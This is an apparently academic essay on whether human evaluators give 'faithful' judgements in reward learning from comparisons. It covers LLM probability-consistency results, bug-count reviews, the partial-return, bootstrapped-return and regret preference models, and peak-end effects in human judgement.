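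GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between their direct estimates and the combined ones, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent. But when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's persisted. Asking several times and averaging the answers would therefore remove much of the problem for GLM but not for Gemini.

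The persistent gaps varied mostly from question to question. Each model leaned only slightly in one direction across questions, and the direction differed between models. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct estimates tended to be higher than the combined ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. On made-up calculations that stated every probability, all seven models had average gaps close to zero. But when X required several linked claims to be true, Haiku's direct estimates were still noticeably higher than the combined ones, even with every probability stated. Gemini and Haiku had their largest gaps on questions with linked claims that gave only verbal evidence.

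The study is small, with a single author and 90 questions in the main comparison, but it suggests that a capable model would be a poor substitute for a person in a test of faithfulness. The best models were within 2 points on average, whereas the Irish students' judgements of wholes and parts were about 25 points apart. The tasks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But developers who replaced people with such a model might find faithful judgements that people would not give.

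Potash also found that within every model, direct estimates with large gaps were less accurate, with average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times those of estimates with small gaps. This is partly unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. An experimenter could use the same idea with human reviewers. If a reviewer's bug counts don't add up, the experimenter can tell that at least one count is wrong without having found the bugs.

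### From probabilities to bug counts

The weather results may not fully apply to features of AI behaviour. In the weather experiments, each feature is either present or absent on a given day. Costello and Watts acknowledge that most natural categories have degrees, which their account doesn't model. Participants also judged from memory, while a reviewer has the code in front of them. If a program has two obvious bugs, most people can probably count and sort them correctly. A reviewer's estimates are likely to go wrong when the reviewer is unsure, which is also when a learner most needs to know what the reviewer believes.

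In their work on support theory, Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. But Costello and Watts found that participants misjudged "and" and "or" about as often with either kind of question. A bug count is more like a frequency, so the violation might be smaller than in the weather experiments, but there is no good reason to expect it to disappear.

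We can work out what the noise account would imply for code. Suppose a reviewer goes through a program of n lines, each with at most one bug, and decides for every line whether it has a bug. They misjudge a proportion d of the lines. In separate passes, they do the same for security bugs and for other bugs. Each count then has the average

(1 − 2d) · (true count) + nd

The true counts add up, so the believed total minus the sum of the believed counts of the two kinds is nd − 2nd = −nd on average. If the program has 100 lines, one security bug and one other bug, and the reviewer misjudges 1 per cent of the lines, the average belief about the total, security bugs and other bugs is (2.96, 1.98, 1.98). The evaluation is −2.96 if the reviewer penalizes the total and −3.96 if they penalize each kind, although the return is −2 in both cases. The difference would be larger for a longer program, even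 with the same bugs and an equally careful reviewer.

Whether the reviewer's numbers add up depends on how the reviewer produces them. If they go through the code once, label each bug they find and then count the labels, the total always equals the sum of the counts for the two kinds. Their belief is then faithful even if they miss, imagine or mislabel bugs. Experiments that collect three separate impressions could therefore find violations that would not occur in a review based on a list of bugs.

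Many features that people care about don't add up to a known total. The simplicity of a program has no exact relation to its readability, nor does the politeness of an answer to its usefulness, so a reviewer can consistently believe in any combination of strengths. An "overall quality" score doesn't help, because nobody has defined it as the sum of the other scores. A test on AI output would have to use features that add up by definition, such as the numbers of true, false and unverifiable claims in an answer. Asking people separately for each of these numbers and for the total number of claims would show whether a gap similar to the 25-point one between wholes and parts appears when people judge AI systems.

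## Do people evaluate behaviour by its returns alone?

Some features other than a total and its parts also have a known dependency. In the two-route environment, for example, the two steps of a route always occur together. An evaluator who sees a clip of only one step may or may not take the other into account, and whether they do can determine whether they satisfy faithfulness.

### Rewards inside the clip

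Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards for the steps it shows. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm makes this assumption, and *SP3O* (2026) still describes it as the usual one.

An evaluator who follows this rule believes (1,0,0,0) after seeing the step from the start to m. Their evaluation is 1 under R = (1,0,0,0) and 0 under R′ = (0,1,0,0). The evaluator therefore violates the condition, because R and R′ have equal returns. If the other clip shows the step from the start to n, the evaluator also chooses differently under the two reward functions, preferring the step to m in about 73 per cent of comparisons under R but only 50 per cent under R′.

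This evaluator saw one step and counted one step, so they haven't misperceived anything. Lang and Forré allow a feature belief to describe either the observation or the unknown trajectory behind it. The count (1,0,0,0) is correct for the clip, but the correct count for the whole trajectory is (1,1,0,0), because the system could only go from m to the goal. The argument for faithfulness depends on the assumption that an observation matters because of what it reveals about the trajectory, so it gives no reason to expect faithfulness from someone who was only asked about the clip.

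If a clip shows a complete trajectory, its partial return is the full return, and the problem disappears. Comparisons are also safe if both clips start in the same state and end in the same state. Shaping changes a clip's partial return by the potential of its last state minus that of its first, and this difference is then the same for both clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated evaluators that compare whole trajectories by their total reward. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for a learner to identify which steps earned the reward.

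There is good reason to doubt that people judge clips by partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't hit anything yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape incurs a negative reward, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the escape.

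Partial return also hides differences that matter to a learner. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long clips equally, so comparisons between them stay the same. But a system that loses a point per step should reach the goal quickly, while one that gains a point per step should never reach it. Evaluators who compare clips by partial return can therefore distinguish between reward functions with equal returns and fail to distinguish between others that call for opposite behaviour.

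### The expected future

A natural correction is to add what the evaluator expects to happen after the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call the result the *bootstrapped return*:

partial return + V(last state)

where V(s) is the future reward that the evaluator expects from state s. Someone who only cares about winning at chess may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses their queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions learned in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also seemed to include anticipated rewards, which suggests that the evaluators were looking ahead.

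For the step from the start to m, the expected future reward is 0 under R and 1 under R′, so the evaluation is 1 under both. The evaluations are also equal for any other clip that begins where trajectories begin, as long as the evaluator expects only possible continuations. This is because the clip's reward plus the expected future reward is the average return of complete trajectories that open with the clip, and reward functions with equal returns assign the same return to each of those trajectories.

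A clip from the middle of a trajectory is different. After the step from m to the goal, there is no future reward to add, so the evaluation is 0 under R and 1 under R′. We can see why from the effect of shaping, with Φ as the potential. The partial return changes by Φ(last) − Φ(first). The future reward changes by −Φ(last), since the potential is zero where trajectories end. Together they change by

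−Φ(first)

This is zero if the clip begins at the start of a trajectory, and it cancels when two clips with the same first state are compared. But an evaluator comparing the steps m–goal and n–goal has no preference under R, yet prefers m–goal in about 73 per cent of comparisons under R′. The evaluator could avoid this difference by also considering what happened before the clip. Anyone who knows the environment can infer that a system arriving from m came from the start, and so believe (1,1,0,0).

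An evaluator's expectations can also be wrong. Suppose they believe that m is a dead end. They then expect no further reward after the step from the start to m, so they evaluate that step at 1 under R and 0 under R′. This violates the condition, because no possible trajectory stops at m.

Marklund and Van Roy's method can learn from such an evaluator because it treats the rewards and the evaluator's expectations as separate unknowns. The clip from m to the goal leaves nothing to predict, so the learner can compare it with other clips that end at the goal to find out whether that step has a reward. If it does, the learner can attribute a low opinion of the step into m to pessimism about what follows. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, the rewards found this way rank complete futures as the evaluator would, even if the evaluator's expectations are wrong. They assume,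 among other things, that the evaluator imagines every future according to the same fixed process and that where a clip ends has no lasting effect on that future.

A test of the idea used two simulated choosers who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and re-enter on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancelled out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice, but neither result shows whether people follow it.

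### Regret

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that the system could still achieve from state s. If chance plays no part, the *regret* of a clip is

V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

A clip's regret is zero if every step was the best available, and positive otherwise. People who judge by regret prefer clips with less of it, so we can take their evaluation to be minus the regret.

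For example, the best achievable return from the start is 1, through m, but a system that has gone to n can only get 0. The step from the start to n therefore has a regret of 1 and an evaluation of −1, under both R and R′. The table gives the three kinds of evaluation for several clips, under R and then R′, assuming the evaluator's expectations are correct.

| Clip | Partial return | With expected future | Minus regret |
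|---|---|---|---|
| start–m | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| m–goal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| start–n | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Whole m route | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Regret is the same under reward functions with equal returns, even for clips from the middle of an episode. Shaping lowers V*(first) by Φ(first) and lowers the sum of the partial return and the best future reward by the same amount. Regret is the difference between these two quantities, so it doesn't change.

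However, regret is not linear in the reward function. For example, the step from the start to n has a regret of 1 under (1,0,0,0), which favours the other route, and 0 under (0,0,1,0), which favours this one. The sum of these functions, (1,0,1,0), makes both routes equally good, so the regret is 0, whereas linearity would require 1. No single feature belief can reproduce these numbers, so the formal definition of faithfulness doesn't apply to someone who judges by regret. The idea behind the definition still holds, as it did for the reviewer who exaggerated the faults of programs they disliked.

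When outcomes depend on chance, a bad decision can have a good outcome, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Knox and colleagues define regret by comparing each action's expected return with that of the best action, so buying the ticket adds to the regret even if it wins. One could instead judge by the *change in expected return*, which is the partial return plus V*(last) minus V*(first) and includes the win. Without chance, this equals minus the regret. Shaping changes neither measure.

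*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but a learner assumes they choose by partial return. In the two-route environment, the learner would conclude that the step to n has a reward of −1 and the other steps have a reward of 0. The m route would then have a return of 0 and the n route −1. Both are 1 lower than they should be, so the learner would still correctly prefer the m route. But the learned rewards depend on the layout. Under R′, blocking the road from m to the goal would make both places worthless, yet the learner would still penalize going to n.

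### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues tested these rules on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first played a game in which they drove a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the team had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

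Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. On a standard measure of prediction error, regret scored 0.57 and partial return 0.62, while guessing 50 per cent every time would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 57 per cent, and the partial-return model about 54 per cent. The gap is modest, and both models left much about the choices unexplained.

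The team also looked at pairs whose partial returns differed by the same small amount. Participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3. This is clearer evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clips. But the analysis combined the van's prospects at the beginning and end of each clip into one number, so it can't show whether people took the beginning into account. For clips from the middle of a trajectory, whether the beginning counts is the difference between regret and the bootstrapped return.

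The study could not have revealed a violation of faithfulness, whichever rule people followed, because a delivery could begin on any cell except the destination and the sheep. For any step, one delivery can begin with that step and another can begin just after it and continue in the same way. If a reward function gives every delivery a return of zero, both of these deliveries return zero, so the reward for the step must also be zero. Faithfulness is therefore satisfied automatically when the features are steps. The results only suggest what would happen in a task with a single starting place, where people who judge by partial return could violate faithfulness.

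We also can't attribute the remaining prediction error to false beliefs. Participants may have disliked hitting a sheep for reasons other than the 50 dollars. They may also have been unable to find the best route, since the team designed the game to make bad moves easy to recognize and the best moves hard to find. Someone who can't calculate V* may rely on a rough impression of progress, which would make their choices differ from those of a perfect judge of regret even if they knew all the rules.

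In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, apparently because the other robot looked clumsy or took an indirect path. But engineers had written the reward, and the volunteers may have cared about grace as well. If so, the list of features was incomplete, and the result doesn't show that the volunteers evaluated their own returns inconsistently.

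### Changing the rule

People can switch between rules. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move participants' choices towards a chosen rule in five experiments with the delivery game and variants of it (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). The table shows the four experiments that did not involve chance. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the intervention had no effect.

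| What the team changed | Participants | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 and 43, with 42 controls | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 per group | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Taught it in one game, then used another | 10 per group | p < 0.01 | no clear effect |
| Changed only the question | 9 per group | p < 0.05 | not significant |

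In the last of these, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to encourage partial return asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the one meant to encourage regret asked which reflected better decision-making. In a fifth experiment, the team added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people judge by the change in expected return, but the only significant shift it produced was towards regret.

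Most of the groups were very small, with nine or ten people who each made up to 50 choices. The statistical tests compared individual choices, so the p-values are weaker evidence of how other people would respond than they seem.

Even so, the pattern suggests that people tend towards regret without training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught the rules in one game and tested participants in another, regret fitted the untrained group's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained in it. Training in regret may have had little effect there because people already tended to use regret. The researchers also suspect that this training tired participants, since those who received it reported more trouble concentrating.

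A developer could therefore cause violations through the wording of a question. Asking about immediate outcomes encourages people to count only the rewards in the clip, even if their beliefs about the environment are perfect. In the experiment that taught people to calculate partial return, participants followed the rule more closely, but a learner that assumed partial return still learned comparatively poor reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out.

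### What the system will do next

The expected future depends on what the evaluator thinks the system can do. A short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a poor driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best possible behaviour in the definition of regret with the behaviour the evaluator expects. In this model, people judge each action by whether it leads to a better or worse result than they would otherwise have expected from the system.

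This rule fits Lang and Forré's framework better than ordinary regret does. Suppose an evaluator expects the system to take either route half the time. Before the clip, they expect feature strengths of (0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5). After seeing the step to m, they expect (1,1,0,0). The difference is

(0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

which is half the m route minus half the n route. It is a weighted sum of true feature strengths, so the evaluator is faithful and gives the clip 0.5 under both R and R′. The evaluation is linear because, in this example, what they expect from the system doesn't depend on R. The belief isn't coherent, since its weights add up to zero, but that is to be expected from someone who is judging an improvement.

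Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such expectations influence people's choices. Some participants watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that drove well. Others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the data quality checks, and the team analysed 46 from each group. They used only the answers people said they were extremely confident about.

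People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. People who had seen the crash also expressed less confidence in the car's safety in their written comments, according to GPT-4's ratings.

This suggests that the videos changed what people expected of the car, but it isn't evidence against faithfulness. Someone who underestimates the car overestimates the probability of crashes that the environment allows, so their belief is still faithful. The videos may also have led people to value caution for its own sake, or made fast driving feel dangerous without any thought about what this car would do next.

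Wrong expectations can still harm training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated evaluators for a system that had to reach a goal between cliffs and sometimes moved at random. Training usually worked best when the evaluator's expectations were accurate. When half the system's moves were random, training on the choices of an evaluator who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for an evaluator who expected no random moves. But when 10 per cent of its moves were random, the evaluator who expected none produced the higher average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the evaluator who was right.

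### Rewards that come sooner

Shaping can also change what people do. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement*, added points to tasks so that good long-term decisions also looked good immediately. Their method uses the best achievable future return as the potential, so the reward for each step becomes the negative of its regret.

Suppose the step from the start to m has a reward of −1 and the next step has a reward of 3, while the n route gives no reward. The m route is better by 2, but someone who looks only one step ahead goes to n. Shaping with potentials of 2 at the start, 3 at m, and 0 at both n and the goal changes the reward to −1 + 3 − 2 = 0 for the step to m and 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 for the step to n. The same person now goes to m, although the m route is still better by 2, with a return of 0 compared with −2 for the n route.

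In four increasingly realistic experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people made better decisions faster and procrastinated less when they received such points. If people had compared only the returns of whole courses of action, the points should have made no difference.

The obvious explanation is limited planning, since the points reduce the need to look ahead. Impatience is another. If a reward loses half its value with each step of delay, the m route is worth 1 under R but only 0.5 under R′. Reward functions with equal returns for a patient person then have different returns for an impatient one, who could reasonably respond to them differently. People may also have misjudged what would follow a step that lost points, or treated the points as advice.

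A person's feature beliefs could violate the condition only if they misjudged what follows, and the misjudgement would have to involve something impossible. These participants were also choosing their own actions, which requires planning. An evaluator needs to plan when judging a clip from the middle of a trajectory, but not when judging a finished one.

### Peaks and endings

When people judge their own past experiences, the way a fixed total is spread over time can affect their judgement even when nothing is hidden. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer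 one.

The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and then some more. Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice by the *peak-end rule*, according to which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), a randomized trial of 682 patients, found a similar effect. For half of them, doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.9 for the others.

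Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a strong relation between overall judgements and the peak and end of an experience, and almost none with its duration. But the average over all moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. The evidence that people don't add up moments is therefore stronger than the evidence for the peak-end rule.

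Duration neglect alone need not conflict with faithfulness. An evaluator who judges the m route by its average moment divides all the route's feature strengths by two and believes (0.5,0.5,0,0). This belief is a weighted sum of true feature strengths, so their evaluation is 0.5 under both R and R′.

The peak-end rule is harder to reconcile with the idea that people evaluate behaviour by its returns alone. On the m route, the rewards are 1 and then 0 under R, and 0 and then 1 under R′. An evaluator who averages the peak and the end gives the route 0.5 under R and 1 under R′, even after seeing all of it. Like regret, the rule isn't linear, so the formal definition doesn't apply to an evaluator whose features are the individual steps. But unlike regret, it gives different evaluations under reward functions with equal returns.

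However, the cold-water choices don't show that people's beliefs violate the condition. Suppose the features are the seconds at full cold and the seconds in the warming water. The two trials then have strengths (60,0) and (60,30), which are linearly independent, so any belief about them is faithful. If a person remembered only 40 seconds of full cold from the longer trial, that belief would be false but still faithful.

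Alternatively, participants may have remembered both trials correctly and cared about how they ended. Lang and Forré's framework allows this, because it doesn't require a return to be a sum of rewards for individual steps. If we added a feature for the pain at the end, the longer trial might have the higher return. Participants may also have relied on an overall impression because it was easier than adding up the moments, a limit on calculation similar to limited planning.

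If people misremember the pain, a learner should correct for the mistake and keep pain short, but if they care about how an experience ends, it should respect that. The studies concern people's own pain, so someone who watches a robot or reads a log of its behaviour may weigh the moments quite differently.
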